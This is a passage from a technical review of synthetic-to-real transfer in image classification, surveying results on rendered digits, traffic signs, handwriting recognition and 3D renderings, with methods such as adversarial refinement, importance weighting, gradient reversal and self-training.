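where $\alpha$ is an upper limit on $2(1-q)$ for every object and must be less than 1. Since $K$ depends only on how much the answers change with the context, one can estimate it without knowing any labels.

The condition on $\alpha$ does use the labels, because it requires the classifier to be right about every object in more than half of all contexts. This is stronger than doing better than random guessing, which is how Jin and Rinard describe it. If the classifier reads an open-topped 4 as a 9 on every background, that object adds nothing to the bias and the maximum amount to the risk. The theorem therefore covers errors caused by backgrounds, but it can't rule out errors on handwritten shapes that the renderer never draws.

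The algorithm is meant to reduce the bias by using misleading backgrounds. It places a digit on a random background and trains the network on the result. The network has then probably learned to associate that whole image with its label, so the algorithm uses the image as the background for a different digit, and the network has to unlearn the association. Occasionally the algorithm starts again with a new random background. For MNIST, each pixel's value is two thirds digit and one third background, so an image might show a strong 8 over a faint 3.

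Jin and Rinard also apply adversarial refinement. Before each training step, the program finds the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss and moves the pixels slightly that way:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x),y)\big)$$

It does this eight times with $\eta = 1.6/255$, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range. The refinement resembles training with noise, except that its changes are the ones most likely to make the current network misread the image.

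The source data had one image per class: ten digits in a standard digital font, 43 drawings of German traffic signs, or a font-based example of each Omniglot character. Every version of the method used ordinary augmentation. For the digits, this included rotation by up to 15 degrees, slanting by up to 40 degrees, shifts, changes of size and perspective, and a random blur followed by a threshold to vary the stroke thickness. The table shows accuracy on real traffic signs and on handwriting.

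| Training method | MNIST | Traffic signs | Omniglot, 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random background for every image | 81.9% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Reused random backgrounds | 88.3% | 72.1% | 69.8% |
| Reused random backgrounds and refinement | 89.7% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Previous training images as backgrounds | 89.2% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Previous images as backgrounds and refinement | 90.2% | 95.9% | 92.2% |

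On MNIST, most of the improvement came from reusing random backgrounds, which puts different digits on the same background. This is surprising because MNIST's own background is blank. Perhaps the stray patterns forced the network to use more of each digit's shape. The full method was only half a percentage point better than refinement with reused random backgrounds, a difference that could be chance. The full method still misread nearly 10% of the digits, about ten times the error rate of LeNet-5 trained on MNIST.

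The full method helped much more with traffic signs, raising accuracy by 24 percentage points. Signs are rigid and their surroundings vary, which is the situation the theorem describes. Jin and Rinard also distinguish the two cases, and identify variation within each character as the main difficulty with handwriting, where the surroundings are plain.

They compare their 95.9% on traffic signs with the 79.2% that another group got by training on 100,000 synthetic images with realistic roads, trees and skies. So good transfer doesn't require realistic scenery. But random variety was not enough, since fresh random backgrounds gave only 72.0%. The large gains came from selecting backgrounds and pixel changes that were hard for the network. The comparison with the other group is loose because the two used different training setups.

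A network trained on real images can still rely on the wrong part of the image. Jin and Rinard trained the same network on real traffic signs, and it scored 98% on real test images. They then tested it on their sign drawings, changing only the background to mislead the network. When the changes were large enough, its accuracy fell to zero.

### From MNIST to four other digit collections

A larger body of work tests such methods in a different direction, from handwriting to other kinds of digits. Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four collections:

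- SVHN, the house numbers from Street View.
- MNIST-M, in which MNIST digits appear on patches of colour photographs.
- SYN, a set of digits rendered from fonts.
- USPS, the handwritten zip codes.

All images were converted to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. Training used no images from the four collections, a setting that researchers call single-source domain generalisation. Later papers mostly kept the protocol.

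With plain training, accuracy ranged from 28.3% on SVHN to 78.9% on USPS. Volpi and colleagues then added images that the network found difficult. Starting from a training image $x_0$ with label $y$, their program changes the pixels to increase

$$\ell(x,y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert g(x)-g(x_0)\rVert^2$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of features in the last hidden layer. The first term rewards images that the network misreads. The second discourages changes to the features, which are supposed to represent what the image shows, while allowing large changes to the pixels. The program adds the new images to the training set, trains the network again and repeats the process for up to four rounds.

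Accuracy improved by a few percentage points on three collections but not on USPS. Volpi and colleagues explain that USPS is similar to MNIST, while their method prepares the network for images that differ more from MNIST.

Later methods rely more on broad, hand-designed variation. *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) builds on an earlier method that passes each image through a filter with random weights. The filter changes contrast and texture but leaves the outlines roughly in place. The newer method applies small random filters repeatedly and also distorts the image's geometry.

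In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) combined 76 kinds of alteration with edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of a digit's outlines. An edge map is nearly the same whether the digit is light on dark or dark on light. They trained one network on both the images and their edge maps. At test time, they combined the network's predictions from the image and its edge map, giving more weight to the image prediction.

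The newest paper, *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), sorts its image alterations into five groups, including one for colour, one for geometry and one that inverts or degrades the image. A second small network summarises the style of a batch of images and adjusts the classifier's features to suit it. The paper's formulas suggest that it also does this with batches of test images. If so, the classifier gets some information about the target that a program reading one digit at a time would lack.

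| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (2018) | 28.3% | 54.8% | 40.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| Added difficult images, best setting (2018) | 34.3% | 60.1% | 45.0% | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| One random filter | 62.1% | 87.9% | 63.9% | 84.4% | 74.6% |
| Repeated random filters with distortion (2023) | 69.7% | 82.3% | 79.8% | 93.7% | 81.4% |
| Edge maps and 76 alterations (2024) | 67.8% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 98.7% | 82.6% |
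| Random augmentation (2025) | 57.8% | 77.1% | 65.4% | 87.1% | 71.8% |
| Random augmentation with averaged weights (2025) | 63.9% | 77.8% | 80.5% | 93.4% | 78.9% |
| Five groups of alterations with style adjustment (2026) | 70.1% | 85.2% | 79.8% | 96.0% | 82.7% |

Of the two methods with random filters, the single filter did better by 5.6 percentage points on MNIST-M, which keeps MNIST's digit shapes but changes their backgrounds. The version with geometric distortion did better by 16 points on SYN, where the shapes come from fonts. So varied texture seems to prepare a network for new backgrounds, while new digit shapes seem to need varied geometry.

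The two rows for random augmentation are from Cho and Chunara, who tried to prevent the forgetting they had found with rotated digits. At regular intervals, their program compares the network's weights with an earlier copy and replaces each of the 80% that have changed most with the average of its old and new values. This raised the average accuracy from 71.8% to 78.9% without any new kinds of alteration. Storing old augmented images and training on them again raised it only to 73.7%.

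None of these methods trains on images from the four collections, but their designers know that digits can be coloured, slanted or light on dark. Including inversion among the alterations builds in some knowledge of how photographed house numbers look. The equivalent for moving from fonts to handwriting would be knowledge of how people vary their strokes. The benchmark can't measure how well a method captures that variation, because its networks are trained on real handwriting.

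### Repeated tuning on the same test sets

Every method in the table has settings to choose, such as the strength of a distortion or the number of training rounds. Accuracy on held-out MNIST digits is a poor guide to these choices, since the methods are meant to improve accuracy on other digit collections. Efthymiadis and colleagues call it malpractice to try several values and keep those that score best on the four test collections, because the scores then no longer measure performance on unseen data. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that this practice favours methods with more settings, which have more chances to fit the test data.

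Information about the test data can leak into the choice of settings even without direct access to the test images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that published scores also contain information about the test data, so a researcher who chooses settings to maximise those scores is using that information. Looking at the target images before choosing the settings has a similar effect.

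Volpi and colleagues note that nobody can choose $\gamma$ properly without target data. We can estimate how much this matters from their published results for all 44 combinations of 11 values of $\gamma$ and one to four rounds. The average accuracy over the four collections ranges from 50.3%, slightly below plain training, to 54.5%. With four rounds, the mean over all values of $\gamma$ is 53.3%, so someone who picked the best value after seeing the test results would report about 1.2 percentage points more than a typical choice would achieve.

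Heidari and colleagues tested how four of their settings affect accuracy on SYN, one of the four test collections, and their main results use the values that scored best there. Near those values, accuracy changed only slightly for two of the settings and more for the other two. It is unclear from the paper whether they chose the values this way or checked them afterwards, but either way the SYN result is not a clean test.

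Efthymiadis and colleagues choose settings without target data by applying their 76 alterations to held-out source images and measuring accuracy on the results. A network would score too well on alterations it had trained on, so they train with half of the groups of alterations, validate with the other half, and then swap. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, models selected this way averaged more than 98% of the accuracy of models selected on the test sets. At an accuracy of 82.6%, a 2% shortfall would be less than two percentage points.

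They used this procedure to select their own entry in the table. That entry averages about 32 points higher than plain training, so direct tuning on the test sets can't explain most of the progress on this benchmark. Such tuning could easily explain the order of the leading methods, though, because they are only about one point apart.

Other differences between papers are at least as large. Heidari and colleagues list an average of 66.4% for random augmentation, while Cho and Chunara list 71.8%. The 98.7% on USPS is also higher than the 96.9% that Seewald got by training on USPS itself, possibly because the two groups used different versions of the collection. Heidari and colleagues report the best accuracy on all four collections, but their comparison omits the 2024 method with edge maps, which has almost the same average and does better on USPS.

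Even with automatic selection, the test sets can influence the results, because researchers since 2018 have seen which ideas score well on these four collections and have built on those ideas. Testing the published networks on digits that played no part in their development, such as those from the Swedish church records, would measure how much of the improvement is specific to the benchmark.

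## What samples of the real digits add

Varied rendering relies on someone's guess about how real digits will differ from the fonts. A sample of real digits replaces some of that guesswork, even without labels. Adjusting a model with such a sample is called domain adaptation. An unlabelled sample gives evidence of which shapes occur but not of which digit each shape represents, and most of the failures described below result from the missing labels.

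### Giving some rendered digits more weight

Suppose 10% of the 4s in a font collection have open tops, compared with 60% of handwritten 4s. Training can compensate by counting each open rendered 4 six times (60/10) and each closed one 0.44 times (40/90). Importance weighting extends this idea to every image by multiplying the loss $\ell(x)$ on a source image $x$ by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, write out why this works:

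$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_S}\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(x)\right] = \int p_T(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T}[\ell(x)]$$

The weighted average over rendered digits equals the plain average over handwritten ones if an image has the same correct label in both sets and $p_S(x)$ is above zero wherever $p_T(x)$ is. If no font has an open 4, the weight for an open 4 has a zero denominator, and there is no rendered image to apply it to. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) call the method inapplicable in such cases, which they consider typical of high-dimensional data. Clean synthetic digits are an extreme example, because almost every handwritten digit differs in some pixels from every image the renderer can draw.

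Weighting is also unreliable when a shape is merely rare. If one rendered 4 in 1,000 has an open top, each of those images gets a weight of 600, so training depends on a few images. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly. In the simulations in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), a model trained without weights could do better than reweighted ones even when the true ratio was known.

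Weighting can also lose its effect as a neural network trains. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training but had almost no effect after 1,000 passes through the data. Weights determine which errors a model avoids when it can't avoid them all, so they matter little once a network classifies every training image correctly. Weight decay restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion. These tests weighted whole classes rather than individual images, but the effect would probably fade with clean digits too, since networks fit them easily.

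### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that holds even where the source doesn't cover the target. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that training could return. For every $h$ in $H$,

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(p_S,p_T) + R^*$$

Here $R^*$ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve. The distance $d$ depends on how often two classifiers in $H$ disagree:

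$$d(p_S,p_T) = 2\max_{h,h'\in H}\big|P_S(h\ne h')-P_T(h\ne h')\big|$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $R^*$. If $h$ misreads a handwritten digit, then either $h^*$ misreads it too or the two disagree, so $R_T(h) \le R_T(h^*) + P_T(h \ne h^*)$. By the definition of $d$, the probability that they disagree is at most $d/2$ higher on handwriting than on fonts. On fonts they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $P_S(h\ne h^*) \le R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound. Ben-David and colleagues state the bound for two classes, but the same steps work for ten.

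For a network trained on fonts, the source error $R_S(h)$ is close to zero. $R^*$ is probably small as well, since one network can learn to read both fonts and handwriting. It would be larger if the same shape had different labels in the two sets, as with the European 1 that resembles an American 7. Checking whether $R^*$ is small requires some labelled handwriting.

The distance is usually the large term. Two networks can read every font correctly and still disagree on handwriting, for example if one labels open-topped 4s as 4 and the other labels them as 9. If $H$ is flexible enough to contain two networks that agree on all the fonts and disagree on nearly all handwriting, $d/2$ is close to 1. The bound on the error rate is then about 100%, which is too high to be useful.

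Actual networks do much better than the bound. With ordinary augmentation, Jin and Rinard's font-trained network misread only 18% of MNIST. The bound is an upper limit on the error, not a forecast, because it has to hold even for the worst pair of classifiers in $H$, and gradient descent doesn't normally return the worst one.

Estimating the distance from $m$ unlabelled images of each kind adds another term, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

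$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

$V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in $H$ are. With $V$ and $m$ both equal to 60,000, this term is about 19, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Johansson and colleagues show that a popular measure of distance can be smaller when the source misses part of the target than when the source covers all of it, so a smaller distance doesn't always mean an easier problem.

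The theory has still helped researchers design methods. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version of the distance by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it misclassifies a share $e_S$ of the source images and $e_T$ of the target images, the estimate is $2(1-e_S-e_T)$. Error rates of 10% on each give an estimate of 1.6, and random guessing gives 0. This suggests training a network whose features make the two kinds of image hard to tell apart.

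### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, do this with a network in three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of features, a label predictor uses the features to identify the digit, and a domain classifier uses them to guess whether the image is from the source or the target. Each training step works as follows:

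1. The program takes 128 images, half of them labelled source images and half unlabelled target images.
2. The label predictor classifies the source images, which gives a label loss $L_y$.
3. The domain classifier guesses the origin of all the images, which gives a domain loss $L_d$.
4. Backpropagation finds the slopes, and the label predictor and domain classifier each change their weights to lower their own loss.
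5. Before the slopes of $L_d$ reach the feature extractor, the program multiplies them by $-r$.

The weights of the feature extractor, $\theta_f$, therefore change as follows:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - r\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

The minus sign before $r$ makes the extractor raise the domain loss while it lowers the label loss. For example, if the domain classifier recognises photographs by their cluttered backgrounds, the extractor weakens the features that respond to clutter. Early in training, the domain classifier's slopes are mostly noise, so $r$ starts at 0. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

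Ganin and Lempitsky's main test for synthetic digits used SYN Numbers, 500,000 images they rendered from Windows fonts. They varied the text, position, orientation, colours and blur, choosing the amounts by hand to imitate the house numbers in SVHN. The table shows accuracy on the target data for this test and three others.

| Source | Target | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Trained on labelled target images |
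|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN Numbers | SVHN | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Rendered traffic signs | Real traffic signs | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

On house numbers (SVHN), adaptation removed 29% of the errors and closed about two thirds of the gap to training with real labels. But the network had most of its accuracy before adaptation. The rendered digits it trained on already varied in ways chosen to suit SVHN, so the experiment doesn't measure how much adaptation would help a network trained on clean digits.

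A failure in the same paper is probably more relevant to clean fonts, which vary even less than MNIST. Adapting from MNIST to SVHN produced no improvement, although adapting from SVHN to MNIST did. Ganin and Lempitsky point out that SVHN is more diverse. Even before adaptation, the features of the two datasets overlapped in a network trained on SVHN but were mostly separate in one trained on MNIST.

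### Matching features to the wrong digits

The domain classifier is trained without labels for which digit a target image shows. If handwritten 4s get the features of printed 9s and handwritten 9s get the features of printed 4s, the handwritten and printed features can match perfectly while every handwritten 4 and 9 is misread.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with numbers in place of images. Source values are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the upper half belongs to class A. Target values are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the lower half belongs to class A. The simple rule that class A lies between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies every value correctly. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both sets evenly from 0 to 1. No domain classifier could then tell them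 apart, but class A is the upper half of the source set and the lower half of the target set. Any rule that is right about a value in one set is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

Perfect feature matching also guarantees errors when digit frequencies differ between the two sets. Zeros made up 52% of the digits on Helali and colleagues' cheques, but they make up 10% of a typical font set. If the features match perfectly, the label predictor must answer "zero" equally often for both sets. A predictor that reads every font digit correctly answers "zero" 10% of the time, so it misreads at least 42% of the cheque digits. Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker but more general limit. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that feature-matching methods are fundamentally flawed when label frequencies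 differ.

Matching doesn't remove every shortcut either. Suppose printed 1s are all thin and printed 7s all thick, while handwritten 1s are thick and handwritten 7s thin. If both digits are equally common, half of each set is thin and half is thick, so stroke thickness matches perfectly across the two sets. A classifier that uses thickness to read every printed digit correctly will misread every handwritten one. Johansson and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that the best and worst solutions can score equally on the training objective.

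Zhao and colleagues tested gradient reversal on MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. They attribute the fall to differences in digit frequencies, though the plots don't rule out other causes. An engineer without labelled target digits would not see the peak and could easily train past it.

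### Redrawing source images in the target's style

Another approach trains on labelled source images altered to look like target images, which Maton and colleagues' GAN was meant to produce. In *Domain Adaptation Based Pipeline for Character Classification and Handwritten Text Recognition*, Imbert, Corbillé and colleagues (2026) train a network to separate an image's content, such as the shape of a character, from its style, such as lighting and texture. They combine the content of labelled source images with the style of unlabelled target images.

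They aimed to recognize 32 kinds of character engraved in dots on aircraft parts. They rendered source characters in three dotted fonts with shadows, slant and blurred backgrounds, and added handwritten characters. The scores are macro F1, which gives each kind of character equal weight.

| Training data | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 9.0% |
| Rendered characters | 48.5% |
| Both | 51.7% |
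| Both, redrawn using 9,314 unlabelled engraved characters | 76.2% |
| Labelled engraved characters | 85.0% |

The unlabelled characters raised the score by about 24 points. Part of that gain may be possible without them, since the best entry in an earlier competition scored 65% without the unlabelled images.

Imbert and colleagues also tested the method on lines of text from five historical documents. They compared the share of characters misread after adapting to 16 unlabelled pages with the share after fine-tuning on labelled pages, which means continuing to train an existing network on those pages. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

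| Document | No pages | 1 labelled page | 16 labelled pages | 16 unlabelled pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konzil C | 9.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 3.1% ± 0.8 |
| Schiller | 16.8% | 12.7% | 6.9% | 1.9% ± 0.1 |
| Ricordi | 25.4% | 22.6% | 9.5% | 14.1% ± 9.6 |
| Patzig | 35.6% | 23.1% | 9.8% | 8.5% ± 3.6 |
| Schwerin | 28.7% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 2.7% ± 2.3 |

For every document, the unlabelled pages gave better results on average than one labelled page, and for four of the five they gave better results than 16 labelled pages. The advantage over 16 labelled pages was larger than the standard deviation only for Schiller. The weakest result was for Ricordi, the only document in Italian, a language missing from the source data. Results on Ricordi had a spread of 9.6 points, so one run might do well and the next might fail, and nobody could tell which without labels.

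### Self-training and compounding errors

Self-training, in which a model retrains on labels it predicted, worked well for Helali and colleagues' forest, which classified most of the cheque digits correctly from the start.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tested a much larger shift in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Their labelled source was MNIST digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, and their target was digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, with unlabelled digits at the angles in between. In each round of self-training, they discarded the 10% of images with the least confident labels.

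| Method | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the target digits | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all the unlabelled digits at once | 38.0% |
| Self-training in order of angle | 87.9% |

The network initially misread two thirds of the target digits, so direct self-training mostly trained it on its own mistakes. A further rotation of a few degrees causes few errors, so when the network took the digits in order of angle, it could label most of each group correctly and learn from those labels before moving on to the next.

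The groups in between must contain intermediate digits. When Kumar and colleagues instead mixed in a growing share of digits rotated 55 to 60 degrees, accuracy was 33.5%, no better than direct self-training. Those digits were still 55 degrees away from any the network could classify.

Errors can still build up along the way. For linear classifiers, Kumar and colleagues prove a bound in which each step multiplies the loss by up to

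$$\frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}$$

plus terms for limited data and for the best achievable loss. Here $\rho$ is the furthest that any image moves in one step, and $\gamma$ is the margin, the distance the classifier tries to keep between the images and its decision boundary. If $\rho$ is half of $\gamma$, the factor is 4, and a loss of 0.1% could grow to 25.6% in four steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case where the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The rotated digits were far from this worst case, with the error rate rising from 2–3% on the source to 12% on the target.

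Self-training also needs something to make the network change its predictions. These already match the labels it assigned, so training can lower the loss by scaling up the logits, which leaves every prediction the same. Regularisation, such as randomly switching off hidden units during training, discourages this. In a separate comparison, accuracy on the rotated digits was 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without it. Using the network's probabilities as labels instead of its single best answer gave 44.1%, because the network already reproduces them exactly.

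A network trained on fonts might self-train on neat handwriting before moving to untidy handwriting. This order wouldn't help with the handwritten Gujarati 6, which Prabhu and colleagues' network almost never recognised, because self-training would mislabel nearly every one. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) proves error bounds for one round of self-training with simpler models, but assumes pure covariate shift and leaves repeated rounds for later work.

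### Labelling a few real digits

Labelling some of the real digits avoids many of these problems and takes little time. Helali and colleagues' forest had an error rate of 2.7% when trained on 640 labelled handwritten digits and no fonts, compared with 2.96% at best with fonts and self-training. At two digits per second, the speed of the person in NIST's test, labelling 640 digits takes a little over five minutes.

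*Few-Shot Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) measured the effect of even fewer labels by comparing fine-tuning on labelled target digits with a method that trains on pairs of digits. A discriminator is trained to classify whether the two images in a pair show the same digit and whether both are from the source. The feature extractor is then trained to remove the differences between source and target images while keeping the differences between digits. This brings handwritten 4s closer to source 4s specifically, which ordinary gradient reversal can't ensure. The last column gives the best result among methods that used all the target images without labels.

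| Source and target | No target digits | Fine-tuning, 10 labels | Fine-tuning, 70 labels | Pairs, 70 labels | Best without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 65.4% | 82.3% | 88.6% | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| USPS to MNIST | 58.6% | 72.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 60.1% | 65.5% | 75.4% | 87.2% | 84.7% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 20.3% | 29.7% | 39.1% | 47.0% | 40.1% |

Plain fine-tuning on one labelled example of each digit raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points. With seven examples of each, the pair method did better than every method without labels. However, the low starting points make adaptation look more necessary than it is. Seewald's network, trained only on MNIST but with more training digits, distorted copies and matched image formats, correctly read 96.5% of USPS digits, which is higher than any figure in the first row.

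A few real digits can have little influence when thousands of rendered ones surround them. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises

$$\alpha\,\hat{R}_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{R}_S(h)$$

where the hats mark error rates on the training images. With 100 real and 10,000 rendered digits, counting every image equally sets $\alpha$ to about 0.01. The mismatch between the two sets can make this combined error differ from the target error by up to $(1-\alpha)(d/2+R^*)$. If $d/2+R^*$ is 0.6, that is 0.59 at $\alpha = 0.01$ but only 0.06 at $\alpha = 0.9$. A high $\alpha$ has its own risk, because the result then depends on whether those 100 digits are representative.

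Recent work outside digit recognition also supports using labels directly. Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, studied programs that locate objects in images and adapt by self-training. They labelled a random 1% to 10% of the target images and added the ordinary training loss on those images. This raised average precision, a standard detection score, by 1.7 to 18.3 points over self-training alone. They also tried ten ways of using the same labels to guide self-training as well, such as adjusting its confidence thresholds, but none was consistently better.

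Synthetic data can still reduce the number of real labels needed. In *Machine Learning for Charge State Characterization of Isolated Double Quantum Dots* (2026), a network that reads measurements of tiny electronic devices scored 61.4% after training on synthetic data and 95.3% after fine-tuning on real data. Synthetic pre-training helped most when real labels were scarce, because a network trained from scratch on few labels was much less accurate.

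Labels also help in choosing between models. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) develops a theory of adapting a model by several methods without target labels, then using a few labelled examples to choose among the results and fine-tune them. Some labelled digits have to be kept out of training to measure accuracy fairly. With 100 such digits, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points. A test of that size can distinguish Kumar and colleagues' failed self-training (33%) from their successful version (88%), but not Ganin and Lempitsky's adapted network (90.5%) from one trained on real labels (92.4%).

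## Whether the gap persists in larger systems trained on synthetic data

Most of the digit networks in these experiments are small. Some larger systems avoid these networks' failures, mainly when the synthetic data cover most of the variety in the real data or when the system has already been trained on other real data. Adding weights or more images from the same generator helps much less.

### Handwriting recognisers on unfamiliar documents

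A handwriting recogniser reads a whole line of text instead of a single digit. In *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025) trained eight recognisers separately on each of seven collections in English, French, Spanish, German and Latin. They then tested every trained model on the six other collections, for a total of 336 cases (8 × 7 × 6). They measured the character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text.

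The recognisers' average error rates were between 5% and 10% on new lines from the collection they had trained on, and between 37% and 54% on other collections, even though the researchers counted only the best of the six possible training collections for each target. The average increase was 37.6 percentage points. The recognisers ranged from 1.7 million to 90 million weights, and the larger ones did no better on unfamiliar documents than the smaller ones.

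Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza looked for the cause by measuring how much the collections differ in text and in appearance. For text, they compared how often each sequence of one to five characters occurs. For appearance, they trained an autoencoder on one collection and measured how badly it reconstructed images from another, much as Wang and colleagues did with fonts. In a factor analysis, which groups measurements that vary together, the text factor had a correlation of 0.62 with the error rate, and the appearance factor had a correlation of −0.3. The negative correlation means that error was slightly lower where the images differed more, although they interpret it as a modest harm from visual differences.

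More likely, the autoencoder failed to capture the visual differences that matter. It rated a set of old German manuscripts and the English papers of Jeremy Bentham as visually similar. Yet one recogniser, a convolutional network followed by a recurrent one, had an error rate of 75% on the Bentham papers after training on the German manuscripts, and only 32% after training on German text in computer fonts. The change of language therefore can't account for most of the 75%, though the two training sets also differed in size.

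The fonts come from a further experiment, in which the researchers rendered 100,000 lines of text in 4,000 fonts that imitate handwriting. The table uses the full results in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models* to compare the error rates of the same convolutional and recurrent network for each collection.

| Test collection | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the best other real collection | Trained on fonts in the same language |
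|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (modern English) | 6.4% | 34.9% | 11.9% |
| Rimes (modern French) | 3.7% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| George Washington (English, 1755) | 8.2% | 31.1% | 16.9% |
| Bentham (English, 18th–19th century) | 4.7% | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| Saint Gall (Latin, 9th–12th century) | 7.2% | 33.6% | 21.4% |
| Rodrigo (Spanish, 1545) | 1.7% | 40.9% | 22.2% |
| ICFHR 2016 (German, 15th–19th century) | 5.2% | 78.7% | 77.6% |

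Training on fonts worked better than training on the best unfamiliar handwriting for six of the seven collections, usually by a wide margin. Over all eight recognisers, fonts lowered the error rate by an average of 6 points when the language was wrong and by over 11 points when it was right. One likely reason is that fonts are more varied, since four of the real collections contain only one person's writing and so offer far fewer letter shapes than 4,000 fonts do. IAM, with 657 writers, was the best training collection in nearly 60% of cases. The old German manuscripts remained almost unreadable, presumably because few modern fonts resemble their script.

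Using the same fonts for every language also separates the effect of language from the effect of letter shape. On IAM, training on English text gave an error rate of 11.9%, while training on text in the four other languages gave 19.5% to 20.7%. A recogniser evidently learns which letters tend to follow one another as well as what they look like. A classifier of single digits has no neighbouring characters to learn from, so this part of the loss does not occur in the digit experiments.

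In *Synthetic Data and Artificial Neural Networks for Natural Scene Text Recognition* (2014), Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues trained networks on rendered words that varied heavily in font, colour, distortion and noise, and these networks read words in real photographs well. The captcha readers that failed on real captchas were also trained on rendered text, but their generator varied the text too little.

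### Images rendered from 3D models

Rendered photographs are a harder test because a program has to imitate surfaces, lighting and surroundings as well as shapes. In *A New Benchmark*, Tang and Jia (2023) rendered ten kinds of object from 3D models, using domain randomisation to vary the size, surface material, lighting, camera angle and background. They trained a ResNet-50 from random initial weights and tested it on new renderings and on real photographs.

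| Training images | Augmentation | New renderings | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000, used repeatedly | None | 87.6% | 23.4% |
| 12.8 million, each used once | None | 98.2% | 25.0% |
| 120,000, used repeatedly | Strong | 94.9% | 42.2% |
| 12.8 million, each used once | Strong | 96.3% | 42.8% |

Every row used the same number of training steps. Without augmentation, training on about a hundred times as many different images removed most of the errors on renderings but raised accuracy on photographs by less than two points. Strong augmentation, which crops, resizes and recolours the images, added about 18 points on photographs. The digit experiments showed the same pattern, since thousands more images from the same fonts made little difference but new kinds of variation helped a lot.

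Reliance on backgrounds doesn't seem to explain the failure. The network trained on 12.8 million images without augmentation still classified 96.4% of renderings correctly when Tang and Jia removed the background. It had learned to recognise the rendered objects themselves, but what it learned did not work well on photographs of real objects.

More varied rendering helped only in combination with augmentation. An older set of renderings of the same ten kinds of object varied only in camera angle and lighting. Without augmentation, networks trained on the older set scored 22.0% on photographs, compared with 23.4% for those trained on the newer renderings. With strong augmentation, the scores were 33.1% and 42.2%.

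The gap can be small when the rendering matches the scene where the system will work. In *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues (2023) built a virtual copy of a table in their laboratory, with the same lamps, camera positions and household objects. They trained one detector, a program that finds and labels the objects in an image, on renderings of this copy and another on real photographs. When tested on real photographs of the table, the first scored 81.9 and the second 87.6 in mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100.

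The detector trained on renderings scored 67.2 on photographs of the objects in other places and 37.8 on video with several objects partly hiding one another. Synthetic training isn't the only cause of these drops. A detector trained on real photographs of one table would probably also have done worse on these tests, since it would never have seen those backgrounds or partly hidden objects either.

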